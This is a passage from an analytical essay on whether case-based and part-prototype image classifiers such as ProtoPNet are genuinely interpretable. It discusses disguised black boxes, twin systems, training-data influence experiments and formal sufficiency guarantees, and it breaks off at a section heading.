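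Premise 3 needs some care, because in one sense people *can* follow an encoder. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that someone with the weights of a modest network could trace each neuron's response to a new image, but would still not know why the network classified it as it did, or how much each neuron contributed. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, review two relevant kinds of opacity. A deep network takes more steps than a person could follow in reasonable time, and people don't know which features it responds to. The second kind matters more for a similarity score, because a sparrow's head can score highly against a prototype without anyone knowing whether the beak, the colour of the crown or the lighting produced the score.

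On that reading, premise 3 is true of the image encoders in dispute but not of NN-kNN on the two-column table Ye and colleagues tested it on, because a person could read the feature weights directly.

### A black box in the form of a vote

An encoder can do more than stretch an axis. It can embed each input as the class predicted by any classifier $g$, however inscrutable. With $C$ classes, the embedding $f(x)=e_{g(x)}$ is a list of $C$ numbers with a 1 in position $g(x)$ and 0 everywhere else. The nearest-neighbour rule then compares these embeddings, and all the tied training cases vote.

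*Claim.* Suppose $g$ assigns at least one training case to class $c$, and more than half of the training cases it assigns to $c$ have the label $c$. Then the vote returns $c$ for every input that $g$ assigns to $c$.

*Proof.* Let $g(q)=c$. The distance from $q$ to training case $x_i$ is

$$\|f(q)-f(x_i)\|=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g(x_i)=c,\\ \sqrt2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The nearest cases are therefore exactly the training cases that $g$ assigns to $c$. More than half of them have the label $c$, so $c$ wins. ∎

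Suppose a black box assigns 1,000 training photographs to "malignant" and 970 of them really are malignant. Every new photograph that it classifies as malignant then gets 970 votes for "malignant" and 30 against. The vote agrees with the black box on every possible input if each class is the most common true label among the training cases the black box assigns to it. This condition is mild, because a black box that assigns training cases to every class fails it only if at least half of its assignments to some class are wrong.

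The result is a case-based classifier, but it is exactly as hard to understand as $g$. The vote claim is still true of it, and so is the sufficiency claim once the embeddings are given, because the tied cases and their labels determine the answer.

One might reply that nobody would be fooled, because every "malignant" photograph would have the same 1,000 neighbours. But a small change makes the display convincing. Let

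$$f(x)=\big(e_{g(x)},\ 0.1\,h(x)\big),$$

where $h$ is any other embedding of length at most 1, say one that records overall colour and composition. Two inputs with the same predicted class are now at most 0.2 apart, while inputs with different predicted classes are at least 1.41 apart. If the predicted class has at least k training cases, the k nearest neighbours all come from it, and $h$ affects only which of its members appear. If $g$ classifies its training cases correctly, the vote is unanimous. A reader sees k photographs that look like the query and share its predicted label. The likeness is real, but replacing $h$ would change the photographs and never the answer.

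Some formal tests can't detect the disguised black box. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) measures, among other things, whether inputs with the same nearest prototype also get the same prediction. The disguised black box gets a perfect result on this measure if it has one prototype per class, with the embedding $e_c$.

Elhadri and colleagues list three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. A disguised black box can satisfy the first two, so the case for interpretability depends entirely on whether the prototypes, and the matches to them, mean what they appear to mean.

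The proof applies only to models whose encoder can be chosen without restriction. If the encoder can only multiply named features by positive weights, and one stored case is closer to the query than another on every feature, no choice of weights can reverse their order. For example, A1 and A2 differ only in their first coordinate, so stretching the axis never makes A2 closer to the query than A1. A person can check this guarantee without knowing the weights, but it does not hold for the class-label encoder.

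ProtoPNet's encoder has far more freedom. If each patch embedding could draw on enough of the picture to reveal the species, an encoder that put the predicted species into every embedding would do very well on the training terms that arrange patches around prototypes. Those terms therefore don't rule out a disguised black box. Trained networks may not behave like one, and only experiments on them can show how close they come.

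### Twin systems

If a vote can reproduce any black box, it is unclear what a case-based classifier offers beyond a black box with similar cases displayed beside it. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call the latter a twin system. A neural network makes the prediction, and a separate case-based module explains it by retrieving similar cases from the same dataset.

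Their example is a network that prices houses. The designers extract from it a weight for each feature, such as size, location or number of rooms. The case-based module uses the weights to find the most similar past sales, and shows their prices as the explanation. From about 1999, a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology tried four ways of extracting such weights. One, called sensitivity, sets a feature to zero and averages the resulting change in the network's prediction over the training set. Which method did best depended on the dataset. Weights of this kind summarise the network, but the network never uses them, so the case-based twin can misdescribe the network much as ProPublica's model could misdescribe COMPAS.

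Keane and Kenny searched 1,102 papers, read 90 in full and found 34 that described true twins. Most of the rest described pipelines, in which a neural network supplies features or weights and the case-based module makes the prediction. They exclude pipelines from their definition of twins because the case-based module makes the prediction. Deep case-based classifiers are pipelines in this sense.

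The two arrangements can display the same cases, but the stored cases cause the output only in the case-based classifier. If a separate network also answers B in the stretched example, and its twin has extracted the same stretch, both systems show B1, B2 and A1. Deleting B1 from the store changes the case-based classifier's nearest three cases to B2, A1 and A2, and its answer to A. The twin then shows the same three cases, but its network still answers B, even though two of the three cases shown are As.

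Someone who finds a mislabelled case can delete it and correct the decisions that depended on it, without retraining anything. This is a real advantage, but it provides control more than understanding, because the disguised black box has it too. If someone deletes the 970 malignant photographs from its store, the other 30 win the vote, but nobody has learned what the black box was detecting.

*Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) describes a system that switches between the two arrangements. The system judges whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference, and searches for neighbours among the network's hidden representations. The researchers use held-out data to find the range of confidence in which the neighbours predict better than the network does. The system returns the neighbours' answer inside that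 range and the network's answer outside it. A reader who saw only the neighbours for a given pair of sentences could not tell whether they had produced the answer or only accompanied it.

### Where Lipton puts explanation by example

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which covers any other information people can get from it. Lipton classes explanation by example as post-hoc and illustrates it with a tumour that a model classifies as malignant because the model treats it as very similar to certain other tumours.

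Lipton's classification covers neighbours that a system reports *in addition to* its prediction, after someone has trained a network in the ordinary way. It does not cover case-based classifiers. Lipton credits the idea to a 1999 paper by Rich Caruana and others, whose title refers to explaining "non-case-based learning methods". Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* also credits Caruana's group, but then gives the neighbours a part in the prediction. When the neighbours vote, they at least partly explain how the model works.

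Lipton offers three tests of transparency, and they give different results for the two halves of a deep case-based classifier.

| Test | The vote | The encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability: can a person work through every calculation in reasonable time? | Yes, with few voters | No |
| Decomposability: does each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation? | Yes, if one takes the similarities as given | No |
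| Algorithmic transparency: do people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution? | Plain k-NN has nothing to train | No |

Lipton says explicitly that the decomposability test disqualifies some models with anonymous or highly engineered features. The numbers in an embedding are anonymous features, and the similarities depend on them, so taking the similarities as given ignores the point in dispute. The encoder also makes the third result less favorable than the one in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which grants k-NN some transparency whatever its distance function. The results differ because Lipton asks about training, and deep encoders have to be trained.

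Failing these tests is only a limited criticism of case-based classifiers. Lipton thinks that even linear models and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because no reader can follow a large enough one. The same would be true of a vote among tens of thousands of cases. Lipton concludes that a claim of interpretability means little until its author fixes a definition. Premise 4 of the objection is a strict definition of this kind.

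### Whether partial transparency counts

Premise 4 treats understanding as all or nothing. Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, argues that it comes in degrees, and one of the models Räz studies is a close relative of ProtoPNet. A generalised additive model predicts with a sum of curves, one for each feature:

$$f(X)=\alpha+f_1(X_1)+\dots+f_n(X_n).$$

People first understand such a model through its form, in which the effect of changing one feature doesn't depend on the values of the others. They then plot each curve and look at it.

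ProtoPNet's class score is also a sum, with one term per prototype, so much of the first stage applies to it, though not all, since a change to the photograph can alter many terms at once. ProtoPNet falls short at the second stage. Each curve in an additive model depends on one number, whereas each of ProtoPNet's terms depends on a whole photograph, which at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours is 150,528 numbers, too many to plot. Räz also reviews a test of understanding based on whether people can anticipate what a model will do without calculating. Someone looking at a curve for age can say what happens to a risk score at 70, but they can't tell from a ProtoPNet match what happens to the similarity score if the bird's crown turns grey. By this standard, ProtoPNet is more interpretable than an ordinary network and much less so than an additive model, which seems about right.

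Creel reaches a similar view by distinguishing three kinds of knowledge about a program: which algorithm it carries out, how its code does so, and what happened on a particular run with particular data. Each kind can exist without the others. Creel argues that removing opacity completely requires all three, but that one can be enough for a given purpose.

One such purpose is finding faults. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* recommends looking at the neighbours of misclassified validation cases, because they often suggest a better distance or better features. If the neighbours look right but have wrong labels, the labels need correcting. If they look nothing like the query, the fault is more likely in the encoder. Partial transparency is therefore better than none, since an ordinary network gives an engineer only its answer, with no neighbours to inspect.

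Creel's paper also gives reason not to make too much of this, because it criticises the idea that a model is transparent once people can trace its successes and failures to particular components. Ray Fair's 1978 model of American elections, for instance, attributes the ruling party's success to a strong economy. This identifies the source of the model's good predictions but doesn't explain why the economy sways voters. Similarly, tracing an error to the encoder identifies where it arose without explaining why.

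Creel counts LIME, a post-hoc tool that Rudin and colleagues consider unnecessary for case-based networks, as a real gain in transparency, although it builds a simple model that the original system never uses. If partial transparency is good enough, then post-hoc explanation can supply some as well. Advocates of case-based classifiers can then still point out that their cases cause the output, but they can no longer say that their models are transparent and explained black boxes are not.

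### Checking a match by eye

Rudin and colleagues give the most direct reply to the objection. They argue that people can check a match by eye without understanding the encoder, and that once people have seen that the network extracted a particular feature, they only have to follow the sum.

On this view, Premise 4 sets the wrong requirement. Nobody needs to know how a computer found that 8,633 is 89 times 97, because multiplying the two numbers confirms it. Beisbart and Räz report a related argument by the philosopher Emily Sullivan that not knowing how a program works need not matter if it performs a known task, such as calculating a factorial.

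The reply works if the encoder's task is known. Multiplication is an independent way to check the factors of 8,633, but there is no such standard for the similarity of two birds' heads. Nobody trained ProtoPNet's encoder specifically to measure how alike heads are, and it could use any visual difference that helped to separate the species. Someone who looks at the two patches can confirm that both show a brown head with a pale stripe, but not that the stripe made their embeddings similar. Rudin and colleagues seem aware of the difficulty. They explain one classification by saying that the bird's head looks like a prototypical sparrow's head, and add in brackets "the network thinks that".

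In the disguised black box, if $h$ matches human judgements of likeness, all the neighbours will look similar to the input, even though their likeness to it played no part in the classification.

A failed check is much more informative than a passed one. If the network gives a high score to two patches that look nothing alike, the person learns that it responded to something other than what they see. A prototype that turns out to be a scrap of text on a mammogram is one example. Inspection can therefore expose a bad match, though it can't confirm a good one. Experiments with human readers are needed to measure how reliably people spot bad matches.

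*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* notes that a person can't easily confirm that the displayed case is really the nearest unless the whole set of stored cases is available. Requiring only that the case be closer than some threshold removes the need for the whole set, but the person still has to trust the encoder's distance.

The other question is what the size of a score means. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* asks what minimum degree of similarity people should expect from an explanation, and has trouble saying what a degree of similarity means. A clay-coloured sparrow's scores of 3.954 for its own species and 1.447 for Brewer's sparrow show which match is closer, but not whether 1.447 is a strong or weak resemblance.

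### The comparison with human experts

Human experts can't fully explain their judgements of similarity either. An ornithologist may recognise a species at a glance but struggle to say which features they relied on. Demanding a complete explanation from a classifier but not from an ornithologist looks like a double standard.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) defends the general form of this reply. It reviews evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent, and suggests that people hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how well humans can explain themselves. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the argument, which it reduces to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent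 is mistaken. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also resists the argument, holding that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some kinds of situation.

Even if the argument is sound, it is a poor defence of case-based classifiers, because it applies equally to every opaque model. If an encoder is acceptable because an ornithologist's eye is just as obscure, then so is an ordinary neural network that retrieves no neighbours. An advocate of inherently interpretable models, such as Rudin, can't use the argument without giving up the main reason for building them instead of ordinary networks.

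According to Lipton, humans pass none of the three tests of transparency. They are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, if at all, because the way they make decisions may differ from the way they explain them. In college admissions, for example, officials have credited decisions to qualities such as leadership when the real basis was often racial or gender discrimination. Comparing a classifier with a human expert therefore groups it with systems that are interpretable only post hoc, which its designers wanted to avoid.

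The comparison does help to justify a decision. Beisbart and Räz argue that people affected by an automated decision mostly want to know the reasons that justify it, which takes less than a full account of how the model works. Comparable sales can justify a house price, much as case studies can support a doctor's choice of treatment. But they would justify the price equally well if they came from a twin system, because a reason can be good whether or not it influenced the model's output.

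### How far researchers in the field concede the point

Elhadri and colleagues searched for work that cites ProtoPNet and kept 53 papers from 17 leading venues, published between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 45 propose or apply methods, five are surveys and only three are analyses. Researchers have therefore put far more effort into building part-prototype networks than into examining them.

The survey concedes nearly all the facts behind the objection. It accepts that matching a patch to a prototype doesn't show whether the network used shape, colour or texture. It also says that the similarity score has no clear meaning, that people see some matched patches as unrelated, and that similarity computed on embeddings doesn't guarantee fidelity. It cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues that found a clear mismatch between human judgements of similarity and the similarity computed by the models.

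The survey is inconsistent about whether part-prototype networks are interpretable. It introduces them as models with built-in interpretability, but its discussion of future research states that they are "not intrinsically interpretable in practice", and its closing section begins a list of their problems with "Despite being intrinsically interpretable". The most charitable reading is that the design is interpretable and the trained models are not. But a clinician diagnosing a fracture would use a trained model, and the design guarantees little about that model without a condition on the encoder, because a vote can reproduce any black box.

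Elhadri and colleagues also explain only part of the failure. They blame the prototypes, which networks learn without labels for parts and which therefore lack a meaning that people can state. Better prototypes would help, since a reader would know what the "that" in "this looks like that" refers to. Yet a prototype clearly labelled "head of a clay-coloured sparrow" could still match a new photograph because of its background. The label describes only the stored patch, so it doesn't explain the comparison, which is what the objection is about.

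They come closer to this objection when they ask what the similarity score represents. They consider having a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describe each likeness in words, for example that both patches show a head with orange and blue colouring. They point out that the description would reflect what the vision-language model detects in the prototype, and might not be faithful to how the classifier decided. It would be a post-hoc explanation of the similarity score, and ProtoPNet's designers set out to replace post-hoc explanations.

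## What can be proved about the cases shown

People can settle some claims about the displayed cases without understanding the encoder, because everything after the embedding is arithmetic. The vote claim is only that the program computes the label from the stored cases by the stated rule, and anyone who can read the program can confirm it. The sufficiency claim, that the cases shown are enough to fix the prediction, takes more work to check. The influence claim is harder still, because it concerns how the model would have differed if trained on different data.

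### What the neighbours' labels settle

In the four-case example with k = 3, the query's neighbours are A1, A2 and B1. Given that these are the three nearest cases, their labels fix the answer of a plain vote. But "these are the three nearest" is also a statement about B2, and it is true only because B2 is 2.2 away and B1 is 2.0 away. In general, a set $N$ of k cases contains the nearest ones if

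$$\max_{i\in N} d(q,x_i)\;\le\;\min_{i\notin N} d(q,x_i),$$

and the right-hand side covers every case that the reader doesn't see. In a system with 860,000 stored embeddings, like the plant-identification system described earlier, a row of 20 neighbours carries an implicit claim about some 859,980 others.

If every stored case votes, the hidden cases matter even more. Under the rule of Card and colleagues, A1 and A2 have weights of 0.368 and 0.237, which give A a total of 0.605. If a reader sees only these two cases and knows that they have the largest weights, then any hidden case weighs at most 0.237. Two hidden cases can give B at most 0.474, so A is certain to win. Three could give B as much as 0.711, so the same two cases would no longer prove that A wins.

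### Deleting a case and retraining without it

If A1 is deleted from the store and the encoder is unchanged, the three nearest cases become A2, B1 and B2, and B wins the plain vote by 2 to 1, as the rule predicts. B also wins with inverse-distance weights, by 0.955 to 0.833, but A still wins with exponential weights, by 0.301 to 0.246. Deleting B2 instead would change none of the original results, because B2 was not one of the original three nearest cases.

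The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes a method that extracts features from the training data and takes a nearest-neighbour vote on them. The vote is simple enough that the method can calculate exactly how removing each case would affect it. The vote stands in for another model, so the result is exact for the vote but only a guess about that model. In a case-based classifier, the vote produces the output, so the result is exact for the classifier itself as long as the encoder stays fixed.

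In a deep case-based classifier, though, A1 would usually have helped to train the encoder as well. Finding A1's effect on the model therefore requires a comparison with a model trained without it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) defines a training example's influence by how much the loss (the penalty for a poor prediction) on a test input would change if the model were retrained without that example. Retraining can move every embedding, including the query's.

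Write $M(S,\theta)$ for A's lead over B with stored cases $S$ and encoder $\theta$, and $\theta_{-i}$ for the encoder that training would have produced without case $i$. The full effect of removing the case splits into two parts:

$$M(S_{-i},\theta_{-i})-M(S,\theta)=\underbrace{M(S_{-i},\theta)-M(S,\theta)}_{\text{through the vote}}+\underbrace{M(S_{-i},\theta_{-i})-M(S_{-i},\theta)}_{\text{through the encoder}}.$$

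Suppose the coordinates in the four-case example come from a trained encoder, and that training without A1 would have shrunk the first coordinate by a fifth. A2 then sits at 0.96 instead of 1.2. With inverse-distance weights A gets 1.042 against B's 0.955, so A wins after all. A's lead was 1.333 to begin with. Deleting A1 takes away 1.455 through the vote, and retraining gives back 0.208 through the encoder. (The plain vote can't show this, since only three cases remain and all of them vote wherever they lie.)

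The voting rule determines what effect deleting a case has through the vote, but implies nothing about the effect through the encoder. Deleting a case with no vote, such as B2, has no effect through the vote, so any influence that case had came through the encoder.

Part-prototype networks have the same gap. During ProtoPNet's training, every image of a species influences that species' prototypes, but the photograph shown beside a prototype is the one whose patch was closest to it at projection. That photograph may not be the one that influenced the prototype most.

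### Whether similar cases are the influential ones

Similar cases might still influence predictions in practice, even if no rule guarantees it. Researchers have tested this mostly on networks that predict without a vote, so most of their experiments measure the influence cases have through training, not through the vote.

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, ran the most literal test of whether a prediction depends on the cases shown. For each of 500 test images, they deleted the training images nearest to it in the network's last layer and retrained the network from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, deleting one neighbour changed the predicted label for 21.2% of test images. Deleting 5, 10 or 15 changed it for about 23%, and deleting 20 changed it for 19.5%. On handwritten digits, the figure never exceeded 1%.

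The change in a fifth of labels may not show strong influence, because deleting 20 neighbours ought to have changed more labels than deleting one. Even more oddly, the average CIFAR-10 image had a lower loss after its nearest neighbour was deleted, and the loss rose for only 30% of images. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no comparison in which they retrained without deleting anything. Two training runs on identical data can produce different labels for some images, so most of the changed labels may have nothing to do with the missing neighbours.

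*Datamodels* (2022) avoids much of this noise by training networks on many random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each test image, it fits a linear formula that takes the set of training images a network had and predicts how well the network will do on that test image. For 20% of test images, removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images, those with the largest weights in the formula, was enough to make retrained networks get the image wrong on average. The best of the other selection methods tested, which included distance in a pretrained network's embedding space, needed more than 600 removals to do the same.

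The training images nearest to a test image in an embedding space can be quite different from the ones the prediction depends on most. Still, the images with large weights in *Datamodels* consistently look like the test image, including those with negative weights, which tend to come from other classes.

Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They used a single encoder to rank training images of the test image's own class by similarity, then removed up to 1,280 of them. This caused errors on 55% of 100 test images, against 31% when the images to remove were chosen with a *Datamodels* formula fitted to 10,000 networks. Choosing them with the formula fitted to 300,000 networks still worked better than using the encoder.

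Singla and colleagues found that neighbours were a good guide to which images mattered to a classifier when the encoder was separate from that classifier and had learned from images without labels. When they used an encoder trained on labels, as ProtoPNet's is, its neighbours were a worse guide. The result therefore gives limited support to the influence claim, because a case-based classifier shows neighbours according to its own encoder, which is not guaranteed to rank cases by influence.

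Results for text classifiers are similar. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) compared similarity with methods that estimate influence from gradients, which measure how each example affects the network's weights. The two kinds of method ranked training examples rather differently. Yet on film reviews, removing the 500 most similar examples and retraining lowered the probability of the original prediction by 0.43 to 0.54, about as much as removing the 500 ranked highest by the gradient methods. Removing 500 at random lowered it by 0.02.

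The results for smaller deletions give less support for displaying a handful of neighbours. Removing the 50 nearest reviews by straight-line distance lowered the probability by 0.028, the same amount as removing 50 at random. Removing the 50 nearest by cosine similarity lowered it more, by 0.072. Pezeshkpour and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that similarity reflects influence.

The newest comparison, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), covers 12 methods, seven language models and five tasks. It finds negligible correlation between rankings based on gradients and those based on embedding similarity. Scores from one kind of method could predict which of two training documents the other kind ranked higher with at most 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the methods disagree, but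 not which is right, because gradients only estimate what retraining would do.

Even the better estimates are poor for single cases. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) compares several methods with actual retraining and finds that all of them get much worse at predicting the effect of removing just one training example. It also observes that similarity has no built-in link to retraining and cannot identify harmful examples, those whose removal would improve the prediction. A neighbour vote does at least include opposing votes, but a case that votes for the wrong label does not necessarily have a harmful effect on training.

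The evidence therefore supports a weak version of the influence claim, that large groups of similar training cases often matter to a prediction. It doesn't support telling a reader that the five photographs on the screen are the ones the model learned its answer from. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models that retrieve the training data most similar to an output under the model's own encoder. It rightly heads the explanation "Similarity not causation" and states that it makes no claim about training influence.

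### The penguin example

Unlike the influence claim, the sufficiency claim can be proved without retraining. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) examines it for ProtoPNet, beginning with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The network has five prototypes, and the names in the table are only for the reader's convenience.

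| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, image 1 | Score, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Total for royal** | | | **115** | **115** |

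The program labels Image 1 "royal penguin". If it shows only the highest-scoring prototype, its explanation is that the picture contains a royal beak, with a score of 8. That seems reasonable, since a royal beak counts towards "royal" and not towards "emperor".

In image 2 the royal beak again has the highest score, 8, so the one-prototype explanation is identical, but the network's answer is "emperor penguin". Both explanations give a score that the network used, so the vote claim holds for each. The sufficiency claim fails because the same explanation fits two different answers.

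### Abductive latent explanations

Soria and colleagues define a kind of explanation that rules this out. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's embedding such that every image for which those facts hold gets the same label. ("Latent" refers to the embedding, and "abductive" is the name that researchers on formal explanation give to conditions sufficient for a decision.) Write $v$ for the image, $c$ for its predicted label, $f$ for the encoder, $\kappa$ for the whole classifier, and $\phi_E$ for the condition that the facts in $E$ hold. Then $E$ is an abductive latent explanation if

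$$\forall x:\quad \phi_E\big(f(x),f(v)\big)\;\Rightarrow\;\kappa(x)=c.$$

Nobody can test this on every possible image, so the check works with bounds. A list of the k highest prototype scores conveys two things: the listed scores have the stated values, and every other score lies between 0 and the lowest score on the list, $u$. The program looks for the combination of unlisted scores that would do most to help a rival label $r$. With $a_j$ for the score of prototype $j$ and $w_{cj}$ for its weight for label $c$, the smallest possible lead of $c$ over $r$ is

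$$\sum_j (w_{cj}-w_{rj})\,a_j^{*},\qquad a_j^{*}=\begin{cases}a_j & \text{if } j \text{ is on the list},\\ 0 & \text{if } j \text{ is not on the list and } w_{cj}\ge w_{rj},\\ u & \text{if } j \text{ is not on the list and } w_{cj}<w_{rj}.\end{cases}$$

If this lead is positive for every rival, the list guarantees the label. If not, the program adds the prototype with the next highest score and checks again.

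For image 1, if only the royal beak is on the list, the unlisted scores can be anything up to 8. In the worst case, the two emperor prototypes and the black back score 8 and the royal crests score 0. The emperor total is then 216 and the royal total 120, so the check fails by 96 points.

The next prototype on the list is the emperor's neck patch, with a score of 3, so no unlisted score can exceed 3. In the worst case, the emperor gets 81 points and the royal penguin 95, so the check passes. Two prototypes are enough to guarantee "royal penguin", although the second is evidence for "emperor penguin". The second belongs in the explanation because its low score shows that the evidence for the emperor is weak.

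Soria and colleagues also construct explanations from distances between individual patches and prototypes, where knowing one distance limits what others can be. Suppose a patch is 0.1 from a sparrow prototype, and the sparrow prototype is 1 from a woodpecker prototype. By the triangle inequality, the patch must be between 0.9 and 1.1 from the woodpecker prototype. ProtoPNet's similarity formula then puts the woodpecker score between about 0.60 and 0.80, so the explanation doesn't have to include that score. The program adds pairs of patches and prototypes until the known distances guarantee the label, then removes every pair not needed for that guarantee.

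### How many prototypes it takes

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each class, and ten is also the number usually shown. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven image datasets and counted how many of the highest scores each prediction needed before the check passed.

| Images | Average needed | When the label was right | When the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
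| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds, 200 species (CUB200) | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Ten prototypes are enough for a guarantee, on average, only for digits. The CIFAR-100 network's average explanation lists nearly all of the 1,000 prototypes the network started with. On the bird photographs, a guarantee takes about 239 prototypes.

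Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations for the networks they tested are misleading. The averages don't fully support this, because correctly classified cars need 12.3 prototypes on average, and many could need ten or fewer. The conclusion is much better supported for birds, pets and flowers.

Wrong predictions need longer lists than correct ones on every dataset that has any wrong predictions, and on Stanford Cars the lists are more than 11 times as long. A plausible reason is that a wrong answer often has only a narrow lead, which takes more facts to guarantee. Soria and colleagues suggest using the length of an explanation as a sign of uncertainty. That could be useful, although a program could also report the lead directly.

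Explanations made of patch–prototype pairs are shorter than those made of scores for some networks, but very long for others. On CIFAR-10, where the encoder produces a single patch embedding for the whole picture, an explanation needs 8.7 pairs on average, compared with 41.4 scores. On the bird images, explanations that use the triangle inequality need about 671 pairs for a correct prediction and, for an incorrect one, all 98,000 pairs whose distances the network computes.

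ProtoPNet is an old design, and newer ones can do better. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other part-prototype networks and compares them. The table shows how many of the highest scores each network needed on the birds.

| Network | Accuracy | Average needed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 218 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 | 211 |
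| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 44 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 156 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 38 |

The Gaussian version gives each prototype a spread as well as a position. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the picture from its highest similarity, so a prototype that matches everything scores low. TesNet uses cosine similarity. In PIP-Net, the prototypes' scores at each patch must add up to 1, so if two prototypes score 0.9 between them, no other can score more than 0.1 there. PIP-Net's training also encourages most of its weights to be zero and allows none to be negative, so few prototypes can raise the score of any given rival class.

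The difference between 314 and 18 is large, and little accuracy is lost. PIP-Net's standard deviation is twice its average, so a few very long explanations probably raise the average and a typical bird needs fewer than 18. PIP-Net is a reasonable starting point for someone who wants the sufficiency claim to hold for a display of ten or twenty prototypes.

But the ranking depends on the images. On Oxford Pets, PIP-Net needed 131 of its highest scores and ProtoPNet needed 99. A different procedure, which starts with the prototypes that have nonzero weight for the predicted class, reduced PIP-Net's count to 30. Counts also vary with the training run. The two papers report 239 and 314 for ProtoPNets on the same birds. Soria and colleagues note that they skipped pruning, a common last step that removes prototypes and would shorten every list. A small count can also be a large share of a model's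 prototypes. ProtoPool's 67 is about 30% of its total, while TesNet's 58 is about 3%.

### Limits of the guarantee

The bounds describe a worst case that may never occur. The check rejected the one-prototype explanation of image 1 because it allowed for a penguin with a perfect emperor beak, a perfect emperor neck patch and a perfect royal beak all at once. It lets each unlisted score take any value in its range, but the scores all come from one picture, and the encoder may be unable to produce that combination from any photograph. Image 2 is likewise a list of five numbers, and there may be no photograph that produces them.

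Passing the check therefore proves that the cases shown are enough, but failing it shows only that these bounds don't yield a proof. The 239 prototypes for birds are enough, but fewer might also prove to be enough if someone could work out which combinations of scores real images produce. "Misleading" is a strong word for an explanation that fails this test, since there may be no real image for which the explanation is wrong.

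Listing all 2,000 scores would restore sufficiency, as a defender of ProtoPNet could also reply. But nobody reads 2,000 scores, and these models have always appealed to people because their display is short. Soria and colleagues accept that their own explanations are often too long to help anyone, and they consider this a finding about the networks.

A guarantee of sufficiency is of little use by itself. The statement "royal 115, emperor 47" is short and sufficient, since any image with those totals gets the label "royal penguin", but it explains nothing. Sufficiency is useful as an additional requirement for a display that is already informative.

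The more serious limit is that all these guarantees start at the embedding. They show that any image with these similarity scores would get this label, but not why this image has these scores. A black box disguised as a vote, with one prototype per class, would have a perfect abductive latent explanation of a single pair, because the input would match its prototype exactly and the triangle inequality would then fix its distance to all the others.

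*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) instead looks for sufficient conditions on the input, for classifiers that measure distance on the raw features. It argues that a list of neighbours is impractical as an explanation when each has hundreds or thousands of features, because a reader can't tell which of them matter. It therefore looks for the smallest set of the query's features that guarantees the label whatever values the others take. In the four-case example, neither coordinate alone guarantees the label. If the first stays at 0 and the second moves to 2, B1 and B2 become the two nearest cases, so B wins. The same happens if the second stays at 0 and the first moves to −2.

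For a photograph, the corresponding explanation would be a set of pixels that guarantees the label no matter how the rest of the picture changes. This guarantee would cover the encoder as well as the vote. Finding such a set takes a great deal of computation, because a program has to account for everything the encoder could do with the remaining pixels, and Soria and colleagues chose to work with embeddings partly for that reason. They also doubt that people would learn much from it. A scatter of pixels that guarantees "clay-coloured sparrow" would show which parts of the picture the network needs, but not what makes those parts sparrow-like to the network.

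## Experiments on trained models

A proof about the vote takes the embeddings as given, so it holds whether the encoder responds to the shape of a bird's head or to the grain of the photograph. Only experiments can show which of these a trained network responds to. The usual method is to change a photograph and see how the similarity scores or the highlighted box change. Some experiments test the meaning claim, that the model finds two cases similar for the reason a person sees in them. Others test the location claim, that the highlighted region produced the score. Most date from 2021 to 2024 and concern ProtoPNet or its early successors, so it also matters whether later networks have the same faults.

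### Similar to the network, similar to a person

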